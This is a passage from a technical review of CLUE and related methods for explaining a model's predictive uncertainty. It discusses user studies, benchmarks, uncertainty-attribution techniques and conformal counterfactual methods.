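- For the last, it was a real data point that a person had picked as similar to the uncertain example.

To avoid choosing the questions themselves, Antorán and colleagues asked a pilot participant to select the test points and pair each with a similar uncertain example. A different participant chose the certain examples for the last group, without seeing the test points.

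Each group had ten graduate students in machine learning, who answered nine questions on each dataset. (Antorán and colleagues mention ten questions per dataset in their 2021 talk, probably because they included one attention check for each.) The percentages of correct answers were:

| Certain example | All questions | LSAT | COMPAS | Model certain about test point | Model uncertain about test point |
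|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2 | 83.3 | 81.1 | 71.0 | 96.3 |
| Chosen by a person | 62.2 | 61.1 | 63.3 | 38.0 | 92.5 |
| Random | 61.7 | 62.2 | 61.1 | 31.0 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 52.8 | 56.7 | 48.9 | 20.9 | 92.5 |

CLUE's advantage comes almost entirely from test points the model was certain about. Judging from the percentages, there were ten of these and eight uncertain ones. The pilot participant had matched each test point with a similar uncertain example, so "uncertain" was the natural guess. Guessing it every time would have been right for eight of the 18 questions, or 44%. The group shown random examples answered "certain" only 31 times out of 180.

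The CLUE group answered "certain" about 74 times and was right 71 times, so CLUEs helped people recognize when "certain" was the correct answer, rather than just making them more willing to give it. People shown examples from sensitivity analysis gave fewer correct answers than those shown random examples.

### How far the user study can be trusted

Antorán and colleagues report p-values of 0.00002 for CLUE compared with the human-chosen examples, 0.00001 compared with random ones and about 3 in a billion compared with sensitivity analysis. They call the test an unpaired Wilcoxon signed-rank test, but the signed-rank test is for paired data. The unpaired version is the rank-sum test, and applying it to the 180 individual answers in each group reproduces all three p-values.

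That calculation assumes that the 180 answers are independent, which they aren't, because ten people answered the same 18 questions. Antorán and colleagues acknowledge that dependence is possible and argue that the p-values are low enough for it not to matter, but they are so low partly because of that assumption. An exact test comparing participants' total scores, with ten people per group, can't give a two-sided p-value below about 0.00001, even if everyone in one group outscores everyone in the other. CLUE's average lead of 3.6 correct answers over the human-chosen examples would probably still be significant, but the paper doesn't give individual scores.

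The small number of questions is a bigger limitation. CLUE's advantage depends on ten test points, each with a single CLUE, and the paper doesn't show whether the advantage was spread evenly over them or came from a few. The study also left out U-FIDO, which had beaten CLUE on LSAT in the simulation, and had no group that saw the nearest training example the model was certain about, a simple alternative that needs little computation.

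Even a larger study of this kind would measure only one use of an explanation. The task, called forward simulation, is to predict the model's certainty about a similar input. People who succeed have learned something about where the model becomes certain, but they may have succeeded just by checking which of the two examples the test point resembled more. They don't have to name the cause of the uncertainty, decide what data to collect or make a better decision about a defendant. The participants were students standing in for machine-learning practitioners, and they saw only one pair of examples per question, partly because they lacked expertise in criminal justice and university admissions. The results may not apply to doctors or judges.

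### A smaller study with a planted cause

For images, Antorán and colleagues created uncertainty with a known cause. They kept only the 4s, 7s and 9s of MNIST and removed two styles of digit from the training set. They picked out 40 sevens with a bar across the stem, found the 12 sevens most similar to each, and deleted all 520. They did the same for fours with a closed, triangular top. The test set still contained both styles, so a BNN trained on the reduced data had high epistemic uncertainty about them.

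Five graduate students saw five digits, each labelled as certain or uncertain for the BNN, and predicted whether the BNN would be certain or uncertain about new digits. They were right 67% of the time. Another five students also saw a CLUE for each uncertain digit and were right 88% of the time.

This resembles a data scientist's search for gaps in the training data, one of the uses that Antorán and colleagues propose for CLUE. But each person answered only ten questions, and the CLUE group saw extra images. A fairer comparison would have shown the other group an ordinary digit that the model classified confidently next to each uncertain one. The students also didn't have to say which style was missing, although their answers would have been easy to score because the cause was planted.

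### CLUE as a method for changing decisions

The first large comparison by other researchers gave CLUE a different job. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021), in *CARLA*, present a Python library for comparing counterfactual methods and use it to test 11 of them. The task is recourse, which means finding a change that turns an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Their three datasets cover income (Adult), credit (Give Me Some Credit) and reoffending (COMPAS), and they explain a small neural network and a logistic regression on each. CLUE's results for the neural network were:

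| | Adult | Give Me Some Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input features | 20 | 11 | 8 |
| Decisions changed | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Neighbours with the favourable decision | 82% | 100% | 99% |
| Unnecessary feature changes | 8.1 | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Forbidden feature changes | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Seconds per explanation | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

A change is unnecessary if undoing it alone doesn't alter the new decision. On average, CLUE made 9.4 unnecessary changes on Give Me Some Credit, which has 11 features. DICE, the method of Mothilal and colleagues, averaged fewer than one on every dataset. CLUE and REVISE had the smallest total changes among the methods that account for relationships between features, but they changed the most features. Pawelczyk and colleagues think this is likely because the decoder reconstructs inputs imprecisely. The "forbidden" row gives the number of changes to features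 such as age, sex and race. Age was the only forbidden feature on Give Me Some Credit, so CLUE's figure there means that it changed age for about 90% of people.

None of these figures measures how much uncertainty CLUE removed. The high success rates are surprising, since CLUE's objective has no target class and Antorán and colleagues found that it never changed a prediction on COMPAS. The benchmark uses different classifiers and a different version of the COMPAS task, and its version of CLUE's search may also steer towards the favourable decision.

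CLUE did much worse in the closest thing to an independent retest, a comparison by Sokol and colleagues. They ran the CARLA implementation with three kinds of neural-network ensemble, and it found counterfactuals in only three of the 27 combinations of dataset and ensemble, once on COMPAS and twice on a dataset called churn. In one of the churn results, the average distance from the original was 3,896, compared with 2.9 for their own method with a distance penalty.

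They again looked for class changes, so these failures don't show that CLUE fails to reduce uncertainty. But the same implementation had success rates of 93% or more in some tests and almost zero in others, which suggests that the method's performance depends heavily on the predictor, the data preparation and the settings.

### Later applications

From 2024 to 2026, there appear to be no published repeats of either user study or the simulated-data test, and no clinical applications of CLUE. In their 2021 talk, Antorán and colleagues named more diverse data as the next step. Most later work in that direction uses related methods with other aims.

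The closest work on larger images is *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*. Its latent gradient search is very similar to CLUE, though the paper doesn't cite CLUE and claims to be the first to use counterfactual images to explain low confidence. Its tests used 600 low-confidence images of a simulated lunar landscape and 600 of German speed-limit signs.

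These tests come close to the fairer comparison that the original CLUE experiments lacked, because the pixel search also takes many steps and has a distance penalty. The latent search reached the required confidence for 98% of the lunar images and all of the signs, while the pixel search reached it for 80% and 98%. The latent search's images were also far more realistic. On the signs, they had a Fréchet inception distance of 8.5 (lower is better), compared with 83.6 for the pixel search and 29.8 for the original low-confidence images. However, the latent search can probably reach high confidence scores more easily, because the score depends partly on how well an autoencoder can reconstruct an image, and the latent search produces its images with that same autoencoder.

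The paper then used a language model in place of a human reader. LLaMA 3.2, a model that accepts both images and text, had to state why the classifier lacked confidence. The percentages of correct answers were:

| What the language model saw | Lunar images | Speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 18.8 | 19.0 |
| Original and plain reconstruction | 34.7 | 30.8 |
| Original and latent-search counterfactual | 35.8 | 29.8 |
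| Original and nearest-neighbour image | 37.2 | 29.2 |

Counterfactuals clearly helped, but searching for them worked barely better than passing the image through the autoencoder. Most of the gain came on images where the cause of uncertainty was random noise. With the latent-search counterfactuals, the language model recognised noise in 73% of the noisy lunar images, compared with 6% without them. It almost never recognised an unfamiliar speed limit, with or without a counterfactual. After fine-tuning on examples of correct explanations, it was right at least 98% of the time from the original image alone, so counterfactuals could add little. The paper calls for a study with people in place of the language model.

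Ha and Bender's diffusion method shows that latent searches can handle much richer images than MNIST. But they found that a substantial change in a predicted value requires large changes to the image. It is unknown whether a substantial drop in uncertainty would require equally large changes.

In medicine, the method most similar to CLUE is TraCE, from *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2022). TraCE compresses medical images into a latent space and trains a predictor that works directly on the codes and estimates its own uncertainty. It then searches for a code with a different diagnosis or age, using the uncertainty estimates to keep the result reliable. TraCE explains a model's prediction, whereas CLUE explains its uncertainty.

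*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes an unrelated method for language models that is also called CLUE. It has a model explain in words which agreements and conflicts between a claim and several pieces of evidence make it unsure about the claim. Across three language models and two datasets, these explanations reflected the models' uncertainty better than those from standard prompting, and human judges found them more helpful. The method does not produce a changed input, so its results are not evidence for or against counterfactuals.

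## Does the difference between input and counterfactual show which features cause the uncertainty?

Antorán and colleagues ask which input patterns make a prediction uncertain and what smallest realistic change would make the model certain. A CLUE answers the second question, because it is a complete altered input whose uncertainty anyone can check. To answer the first, they subtract the original input from its CLUE and treat the features that differ as responsible for the uncertainty. But a large difference shows only that the search changed a feature a lot, not that the change removed much uncertainty.

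An uncertainty attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributes to the uncertainty. The scores usually add up to the total uncertainty, or to the difference between the input's uncertainty and that of some reference input.

### A large change with a small effect

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a classifier gives the first of two classes the probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), with s = x₁ + 12x₂

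The original image is black, so p is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.693 nats. The decoder always makes the first pixel three times as bright as the second, and the search ends at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2. The entropy of this CLUE is 0.191 nats, which is 0.502 nats lower than the original's.

| | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Change in brightness | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Value in CLUE's squared map | 0.36 | 0.04 |
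| Entropy removed by changing this pixel alone | 0.043 | 0.407 |

The map makes the first pixel look nine times as important as the second, but changing the first alone removes about a tenth as much entropy as changing the second alone. The first pixel changed so much because the decoder ties it to the second. Reconstruction error can also make a pixel look more important than it is.

The two separate effects add up to 0.450 nats, so an attribution needs a rule for dividing the remaining 0.05. One rule, integrated gradients, changes one image into the other in small steps and assigns each pixel the change in entropy that its own change produces, which gives 0.100 for the first pixel and 0.402 for the second. Another rule, the Shapley value, averages each pixel's effect over the possible orders in which the pixels change, which gives 0.069 and 0.433. Both rules attribute more to the second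 pixel, but by different amounts, so there is no single correct division even with full knowledge of the model.

The difference between input and counterfactual can also miss a feature that contributes to the uncertainty. CLUE's distance penalty favours the smallest change that makes the model confident, so the search may leave other sources of uncertainty unchanged. For the employee aged 22 with 30 years of service, the difference may show only one of the two conflicting entries.

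### From the counterfactual back to the input

Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, also search for a confident counterfactual, but they use it as the starting point for an attribution. With g for the decoder, x for the input and m for the number of latent dimensions, they look for the code z⁰ that minimises

d(g(z), x) + (1/2m) Σⱼ zⱼ²

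on the condition that the classifier gives almost all the probability to the class it already predicted for x. In practice, they enforce the condition with a large penalty on the negative log-probability of that class, and they start from the encoder's mean, as CLUE does.

The condition leaves almost no entropy in the counterfactual, which CLUE doesn't guarantee. The path back to x therefore has to explain nearly all the uncertainty about x. The squared term, which CLUE's objective lacks, penalises codes that are unlikely under the prior. It discourages codes far from the origin but doesn't keep them out of the gaps between clusters. In the one-dimensional example with clusters at −0.95 and 0.95, the penalty is 0.45 at the cluster centres and zero in the middle of the gap.

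Keeping the predicted class is also a drawback when two classes are almost equally likely. If a digit has a probability of 0.51 for 7 and 0.49 for 9, the method compares it only with a clear 7. A slightly different training run could have made 9 the predicted class and changed every score.

The attribution then proceeds as follows:

1. Repeat the search without the confidence condition, to find a code z that reconstructs x well.
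2. Move in a straight line through latent space from z⁰ to z and decode the codes along the way. For a digit, this gives a series of images that gradually turn a clear version into the ambiguous one.
3. Continue from the reconstruction to x along a straight line in pixel space, to account for whatever the decoder missed.
4. At each step, multiply the change in each pixel by the gradient of the entropy with respect to that pixel, and add up the results.

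For the latent part of the path, the score of pixel i is

aᵢ = Σⱼ (zⱼ − zⱼ⁰) ∫₀¹ (∂H/∂xᵢ)(∂gᵢ/∂zⱼ) dα

where α runs from 0 at the counterfactual to 1 at the reconstruction. Perez and colleagues approximate the integral with 50 steps for small greyscale images and 25 for photographs of faces.

Over the whole path, the scores add up to H(x) − H(x⁰), where x⁰ is the counterfactual. Since H(x⁰) is close to zero, they account for almost all of the input's entropy, a property called completeness. A positive score means the pixel's change added uncertainty along the path from the clear image to the ambiguous one, and a negative score means it reduced uncertainty. A pixel that changes without affecting the classifier gets a score of zero, even if it would be bright on a difference map.

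Ordinary integrated gradients usually starts from a plain black image. It multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from that image, so a pixel that is black in the input always scores zero. If the model is unsure because the loop of a 9 is open, the pixels in the gap score zero. They can get a score if the starting image is a counterfactual 9 with a closed loop, because it has ink there. Antorán and colleagues compared CLUE with LIME and SHAP and described the ability to suggest additions as unique to CLUE. Integrated gradients also has this ability when its path starts from a counterfactual.

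### The blurring test

Perez and colleagues tested the scores on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CelebA photographs, with separate classifiers for smiles, arched eyebrows and bags under the eyes. They blurred the pixels in order, starting with those that supposedly contributed most to the uncertainty, and recorded the largest reduction in entropy so far. For CLUE, the pixel scores were the difference between the image and its counterfactual. The table shows the percentage of entropy removed:

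| Source of the pixel scores | Digits, 1% mark | Digits, 5% mark | Clothing, 5% | Smiles, 5% | Eyebrows, 5% | Eye bags, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE difference | 26 | 29 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from a plain image | 47 | 51 | 20 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients from the counterfactual | 75 | 87 | 43 | 18 | 21 | 15 |
| Latent path from the counterfactual | 75 | 87 | 39 | 32 | 24 | 17 |

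The marks refer to the images' information content, estimated from compressed file sizes, so 1% does not mean 1% of the pixels.

On digits, the latent path is no better than a straight line from the same counterfactual, so most of the advantage over ordinary integrated gradients comes from the counterfactual. On clothing, the latent path is slightly worse than the straight line. Perez and colleagues explain that simple greyscale images are so close to their counterfactuals that the images along a straight line between them stay realistic. The latent path is clearly better only for smiles. For eyebrows and eye bags, it leads by two or three percentage points.

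The test doesn't isolate the effect of subtraction, though, because CLUE and the method of Perez and colleagues also use different searches, which produce different counterfactuals. Subtracting the input from the near-certain counterfactual would have shown how much of the gap between 26% and 75% comes from using the entropy gradient, but the benchmark doesn't include that comparison.

The latent method still depends on its VAE. In a separate test on digits, the entropy removed at the 1% mark was 47% with 4 latent dimensions, 70% with 16 and 74% with 32. It barely rose beyond 32 dimensions. Perez and colleagues attribute the stable results in large latent spaces to the penalty on unlikely codes.

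They also ran the test in reverse, revealing pixels in a blurred image in the order that should lower its entropy. On digits, every method scored between 0.95 and 1, so the reversed test hardly distinguished them. On smiles, the latent path scored 0.74 and CLUE 0.35.

Blurring suits attributions better than counterfactuals because it can soften a misleading stroke but can't draw a missing one. For example, if a CLUE closes the loop of a 9, blurring the pixels in the gap will at most spread some grey from the nearby ink. Antorán and colleagues built CLUE to propose a complete change, and they showed participants in their main user study the altered inputs, not rankings of features.

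This only partly explains CLUE's low scores. Paths from a counterfactual can also assign high importance to missing ink, yet they did much better in the same test. It is reasonable to test CLUE's difference maps as attributions because Antorán and colleagues claim that CLUE identifies the features responsible for uncertainty. They left a quantitative comparison with feature-importance methods to future work.

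A more suitable test would copy the top-ranked pixels from the counterfactual into the original, so that additions count as well as removals. In the two-pixel example, copying the pixel that CLUE's map ranks first would reduce uncertainty by 0.043 nats, while copying the one that integrated gradients ranks first would reduce it by 0.407. But on real images, a partial copy could look unrealistic and create new uncertainty.

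Blurring has this problem too. Perez and colleagues used the weakest blur that made the model as uncertain as possible about fully blurred images. With a much stronger blur, all the methods did worse because the images no longer resembled the training data.

### Passing the uncertainty back through the network

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, dispense with both the counterfactual and the generative model. Their method, UA-Backprop, starts from the uncertainty of an ensemble of networks and passes it back to the pixels in three steps:

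1. Divide the uncertainty among the classes. For total entropy, a class with probability p receives −p log p, so an even split between 7 and 9 assigns 0.347 nats to each.
2. Pass each class's share to the logits (the raw class scores). Most of it goes to the logit of the same class.
3. Use the network's gradients to map the pixels that influence each logit. Scale each map to add up to one, multiply it by the logit's share, add the maps and average over the networks.

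The pixel scores add up to the uncertainty, but the scaling in the third step guarantees this completeness even if the maps highlight the wrong pixels. The scores are never negative, because Wang and colleagues assume that imperfect features can only add to uncertainty. A map therefore can't show that a stroke makes the model more confident.

Wang and colleagues repeated the blurring test for epistemic uncertainty, with marks that count pixels instead of information content. The table shows the percentage of epistemic uncertainty removed:

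| Method | MNIST, 2% | MNIST, 5% | CIFAR-10, 2% | CIFAR-10, 5% | SVHN, 2% | SVHN, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-Backprop | 64.8 | 85.0 | 62.9 | 84.8 | 62.5 | 75.8 |
| CLUE | 61.4 | 87.4 | 29.1 | 62.8 | 17.1 | 35.2 |
| δ-CLUE | 62.5 | 90.1 | 41.5 | 57.7 | 14.6 | 29.5 |
| Plain gradient | 50.6 | 74.1 | 57.8 | 79.8 | 55.5 | 70.5 |

In Wang and colleagues' test on MNIST, CLUE is close to UA-Backprop when 2% of the pixels (about 16) are blurred, and slightly ahead at 5%. CLUE's results here are far better than the 26% and 29% that Perez and colleagues found. But Wang and colleagues measured a different kind of uncertainty, used only the 100 most uncertain digits, chose the most effective blur for each image and reported medians. CLUE's score in a blurring test therefore depends a good deal on how the test is done.

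On the colour images, even the plain gradient does better than CLUE. A likely reason is that the VAEs reproduced these images poorly. Wang and colleagues say that CLUE-based methods tend to mark many boundary regions, and that the generative models in these methods may struggle to produce a less uncertain version of a complex image. They used existing VAE code and weighted uncertainty and reconstruction equally, so a better VAE or more careful tuning might reduce the gap.

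They also ran a test with a known source of uncertainty. They replaced a 10 × 10 patch of each image with the same area from a random training image, and kept the 200 images whose uncertainty rose the most. For each method, they found the 10 × 10 box with the highest average score and divided its overlap with the planted patch by their combined area. Across three sets of colour images, this ratio averaged 0.311 for UA-Backprop and 0.192 for CLUE. It exceeded 0.5 in 26% of cases for UA-Backprop and 11% for CLUE. This is more direct evidence than the blurring test gave that CLUE's difference maps locate faults poorly in complex images, although UA-Backprop also missed most of the patches by the 0.5 standard.

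UA-Backprop is faster than CLUE because it needs no search for each image. It took 0.34 seconds for a digit and 0.46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, while CLUE took 6.93 and 18.43 seconds.

### Shapley values for entropy

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) applies the Shapley rule to uncertainty. The method starts with none of the input's features known, reveals them one at a time, and credits each one with the resulting change in expected entropy, averaged over all possible orders. The scores add up to the entropy for this input minus the average entropy over the data. They therefore explain why the model is more uncertain about this input than usual, whereas a path from a counterfactual explains why it is more uncertain about this input than about a clear version of it.

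Watson and colleagues give an example in which explaining the prediction doesn't explain its uncertainty. X and Z are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the outcome Y has mean X and normally distributed noise with standard deviation Z. Shapley values for the prediction attribute it entirely to X, but Z alone determines the uncertainty. Shapley values for the entropy are zero for X and 1 + log Z for Z. The value for Z is 1 nat when Z = 1 and −1.3 nats when Z = 0.1, because the outcome is then much less noisy than average.

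In a simulation with ten features, five affected only the noise and five affected only the expected value. The uncertainty scores for the second five clustered around zero. On pairs of easily confused MNIST digits, the upper loop of a 9 reduced epistemic uncertainty, while the odd angle and small bottom loop of an 8 increased it. Watson and colleagues judged the digit maps by eye, so the simulation is the stronger evidence.

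The method also works with models that CLUE can't search by gradient, such as decision trees. The main obstacle is the number of feature combinations. With 40 features there are over 500 billion, so in practice one has to sample them. One also has to fill in the features that are not yet known, and doing this carelessly can create unrealistic inputs. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) applies this approach to models with several related outputs, where a feature can affect both the uncertainty of each output and the dependence between them.

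### Disagreement among explanations

Another approach attributes the disagreement among the networks in an ensemble to the input features. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) explains each network's prediction separately and calculates the covariance of the explanations. If each network's feature scores add up to its prediction, the entries of the covariance matrix add up to the variance of the predictions. The diagonal entries are the contributions of single features, and the others are the contributions of pairs.

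The pairs matter because disagreements about individual features can cancel. Suppose one network gives two features scores of 3 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 3. Both networks predict 4, so the variance is zero. The covariance matrix has 1 for each feature and −1 in both entries for the pair, so its entries also add up to zero. A map of the diagonal alone would attribute uncertainty to both features, although there is none. Bley and colleagues also summarize the matrix by dividing each pair's contribution equally between its two features, which correctly gives both features zero here. For the employee record with conflicting age and service, the full matrix could show a joint contribution that a difference map cannot.

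This method needs no generative model, and Bley and colleagues object to CLUE partly because bias in its generator can affect the explanation. However, this method explains only the variance between networks, not the noise that every network predicts.

### How reliable are the attributions?

Attribution has become "the predominant approach" to explaining uncertainty, according to Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, who list CLUE among the first methods in the field. They also found that researchers test attributions in inconsistent ways, and they propose eight metrics for five properties:

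- Correctness is whether changing the highest-scoring features lowers the uncertainty.
- Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same scores.
- Continuity is whether similar inputs get similar scores.
- Compactness is whether a few features receive most of the total score.
- Conveyance is whether uncertainty from a known source shows up in the right features.

Schiller and colleagues tested the metrics on the covariance method, using only its diagonal, with several ways of explaining the individual predictions. On a wine quality dataset, the version based on sampled Shapley values had the best continuity, but its feature rankings had a correlation of at most 0.014 between runs. Someone who compared the methods only on continuity would have chosen one whose rankings are close to random.

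The two metrics for conveyance also disagreed. One makes a feature abnormal and checks whether it rises in the ranking, and the other compares the scores with a mathematical approximation of how the uncertainty spreads. On the wine data, the correlation between them stayed within 0.11 of zero. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the metrics capture different aspects of conveyance, but a near-zero correlation could also mean that at least one of them is mostly noise.

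Their results also raise doubts about the blurring tests. Across inputs, the correctness scores of different attribution methods had an average correlation of 0.82 on the wine data but only 0.04 on MNIST, where the metric blurs pixels. Schiller and colleagues warn that altering high-scoring features can push an input outside the training distribution and create new uncertainty. Perez and Wang each relied largely on tests of this kind to rank CLUE against its rivals.

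Planting a known fault avoids guessing the cause, but it didn't give clear results on images either. When Schiller and colleagues made a wine feature abnormal, the gradient-based methods usually ranked it much higher than before, typically by the equivalent of a rise from seventh place to second. When they inverted the colours of small patches in MNIST digits, every method ranked the altered pixels lower than before, on average. They could not tell whether the attributions had failed or the inverted patches were a poor test. They also did not test CLUE's difference maps or the path method of Perez and colleagues.

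## Can counterfactuals be kept realistic without a latent search?

CLUE uses a generative model to keep its counterfactuals realistic while lowering the predictor's uncertainty. If a predictor is confident only about inputs that resemble its training data, lowering its uncertainty should itself produce realistic counterfactuals, without a generative model.

*Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (Schut, Key and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to ordinary counterfactuals, which explain a prediction by showing how changing the input would change it. The model must have low uncertainty on the changed input. CLUE explains the uncertainty itself, so it has nothing to explain when a 9 is clearly written, but an ordinary counterfactual can still show what would turn that 9 into a 4.

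### Low uncertainty as a stand-in for realism

Schut and colleagues want a counterfactual to be both realistic and unambiguous. In one of their examples, a model classifies a house as unlikely to sell for $300,000. A counterfactual that rebuilds the garage as 100 small rooms would be unrealistic. A house that one buyer would value above $300,000 and another below it is realistic but ambiguous.

They call a counterfactual x′ realistic if it is likely among inputs of the target class y′. By Bayes' rule, this likelihood is

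p(x′ | y′) ∝ p(y′ | x′) p(x′)

The classifier supplies p(y′ | x′). Estimating p(x′) normally requires a generative model, but Schut and colleagues use epistemic uncertainty as a substitute, because it should rise as an input moves away from the training data. Aleatoric uncertainty measures how ambiguous the input's class is. The total entropy H includes both uncertainties, so their objective starts as a weighted sum of H and the classification loss −log p(y′ | x′).

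They then drop H. The loss is lowest when the target class has a probability of 1, where H is also zero. No real network reaches 1, but the goal of the search is 0.99. At that probability, with ten classes, the entropy H is at most 0.078 nats, far below the 0.5 at which Antorán and colleagues reject a digit.

The remaining loss is the one a targeted adversarial attack minimises, so protection against meaningless changes has to come mostly from the predictor. For MNIST, Schut and colleagues average the probabilities from an ensemble of 50 networks. The average must reach 0.99, so each network must give the target class a probability of at least 0.5, even if the other 49 give it 1. Adversarial noise would therefore have to work on all 50 at once. They also add adversarial examples to the training data so that the networks learn to ignore such noise.

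### Changing one feature at a time

The search adapts an existing method for generating adversarial examples:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to each feature, averaged over the ensemble.
2. Take the feature with the largest gradient and change it by a fixed amount δ.
3. Repeat until the average probability of the target class reaches 0.99 or the steps run out.

On MNIST, δ is 0.2 and each pixel can change at most five times, which is enough to turn a black pixel white. The objective has no distance penalty. Changing one feature at a time is what keeps the number of changed features small. The user can also lock a feature, such as the location of a house, which is difficult in CLUE. (The printed algorithm moves each feature in the direction that raises the loss, so the program behind the results presumably moves it the other way.)

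Schut and colleagues compared their search with the original attack and with a method by Van Looveren and Klaise, which uses an autoencoder to steer the counterfactual towards a typical example of the target class. Their measure of realism, IM1, uses one autoencoder trained only on the target class and another trained only on the original class. It divides the first one's reconstruction error by the second one's, so a value below 1 means that the counterfactual looks more like the target class. Lower is better in every column:

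| Dataset | IM1: greedy search | IM1: autoencoder method | IM1: attack | L1 change: greedy search | L1 change: autoencoder method | L1 change: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.98 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 38.3 | 47.7 | 14.4 |
| Breast cancer | 0.89 | 2.81 | 1.06 | 2.57 | 1.27 | 1.23 |
| Boston housing | 0.85 | 2.55 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The greedy search has the best IM1 on all three datasets, but on the two tabular ones it changes the input about twice as much as the other methods do. On MNIST, a score of 0.98 means the two autoencoders reconstruct the counterfactual almost equally well. IM1 is an imperfect measure of realism, because an input that both autoencoders reconstruct badly can still score below 1. The lead on breast cancer is also doubtful, because Van Looveren and Klaise reported a score about as good for their own method, though Schut and colleagues could not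 reproduce it.

In the images, the greedy search makes sensible large changes, such as adding a stroke that closes the top of a 4 to make a 9. The strokes are rougher than real handwriting because the search changes pixels one by one. Adding networks to the ensemble improved IM1 up to about ten networks, where it levelled off. Adversarial training improved IM1 further but made the changes less sparse.

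### The case against a generative model, and the reply

Schut and colleagues object to auxiliary generative models because they take work to build, train and maintain, and because some datasets are hard to model. They also note that when the generative model produces the counterfactuals, its faults carry over, such as the blur typical of a VAE, and that methods that add an autoencoder to the loss often have several weights to tune.

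An ensemble of 50 networks also takes considerable compute. Schut and colleagues reply that applications which need explanations often need uncertainty estimates anyway. This is a good argument in CLUE's case, because anyone who wants to explain a predictor's uncertainty already has a predictor that estimates it.

More seriously, the method can only be as good as those estimates, and Bayesian networks can be confident far from their training data. To test this, Schut and colleagues compared the entropy for real breast-cancer records with the entropy for random numbers. Entropy from a single network trained in the ordinary way did not distinguish the two, while entropy from an adversarially trained ensemble of 50 separated them clearly. But random numbers are an easy test, because a gradient search looks for inputs that make the model confident and so can find rare exceptions that random sampling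 would miss. This is how Antorán Cabiscol's single gradient step made a Bayesian network confident about a digit covered in noise.

DeDUCE, a method that Höltgen, Schut and colleagues proposed later in 2021, gets its uncertainty estimates from a single network. It models the density of the network's internal features for the training data and treats low density as high epistemic uncertainty. The network must be trained to keep distances between features roughly in line with distances between inputs, so that an unfamiliar image doesn't get features like those of the training data. Training one such network is far less work than training an ensemble, but DeDUCE reintroduces a density model, although a simple one. The method could also miss an unrealistic detail that the features don't capture.

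### Requiring real data nearby

Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *CONFEX*, use held-out data to check whether the predictor's confidence is justified. The method builds on conformal prediction, as ECCCo does. ECCCo penalises large sets of credible labels, whereas CONFEX requires the set C(x), at a chosen error rate α, to contain only the target label y⁺. Among all inputs that meet this condition, it looks for the one closest to the original:

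minimise d(x′, x₀), subject to C(x′) = {y⁺}

One alternative to a latent search is mixed-integer linear programming, which describes the predictor with linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Random forests and common kinds of neural network can be described this way. Unlike a gradient search, the solver can't get stuck in a local minimum. Apart from numerical errors, it finds the closest valid input if there is one.

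Conformal prediction usually guarantees that its prediction sets contain the true label at least 1 − α of the time, averaged over new inputs that resemble the held-out data. This guarantee doesn't extend to counterfactuals, because an optimiser chooses them. In an illustration with two features, a simple version of CONFEX returned a counterfactual in an area with no data.

The full method, CONFEX-Tree, therefore divides the held-out data into small boxes and calculates a separate threshold for each. A setting called the bandwidth limits the width of the boxes. If an input is too far from the data in its box, CONFEX-Tree treats every label as credible, so that input can't be a counterfactual. Each counterfactual must therefore have held-out examples nearby, which keeps it realistic.

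For new inputs that fall naturally into a box g, the guarantee is

P(y ∈ C(x) | x ∈ g) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.1, the 90% guarantee applies to all inputs that fall into a box, but CONFEX returns only inputs with a single label, and those labels can be correct less often. Suppose that 100 new inputs fall into a box. For 80 of them, the set contains both labels, so it must include the true one. The other 20 each get a single label, and half of those labels are wrong. The sets then contain the true label for 90 of the 100 inputs, which satisfies the guarantee even though only 10 of the 20 single labels are correct.

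Bilkhoo and colleagues tested how much this matters. A generated counterfactual has no known true label, so they checked the label of the closest real test example that met the same condition. For a neural network trained on California Housing, the label was correct in 100% of cases with a bandwidth of 0.05, 94% with 0.1, 84% with 0.15 and 69% with 0.2, against a target of 90%. For a random forest, it was correct in 57% of cases with a bandwidth of 0.2. The boxes have to be small for the method to work as intended, but the guarantee can't be used to determine how small.

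To measure realism, they used the local outlier factor, which classifies each counterfactual as consistent with real examples of the target class or as an outlier. The percentages below follow from their average scores for neural networks:

| Method | Distance, California Housing | Consistent with real data, California Housing | Consistent with real data, German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest class change | 0.02 | 69% | 75% |
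| Direct gradient search | 0.08 | 74% | 89% |
| Greedy search with one network | 1.71 | 1% | 49% |
| ECCCo | 0.35 | 20% | 61% |
| CONFEX without boxes | 0.03 | 68% | 62% |
| CONFEX-Tree | 0.21 | 86% | 100% |

The greedy search is the method of Schut and colleagues with a single network in place of the ensemble. Its results suggest how much the method depends on good uncertainty estimates, but they are not a fair test of the full method. On California Housing, the search moved a long way and almost never reached a realistic input. On German Credit, about half of its counterfactuals were realistic, which was still the lowest share of any method in the table.

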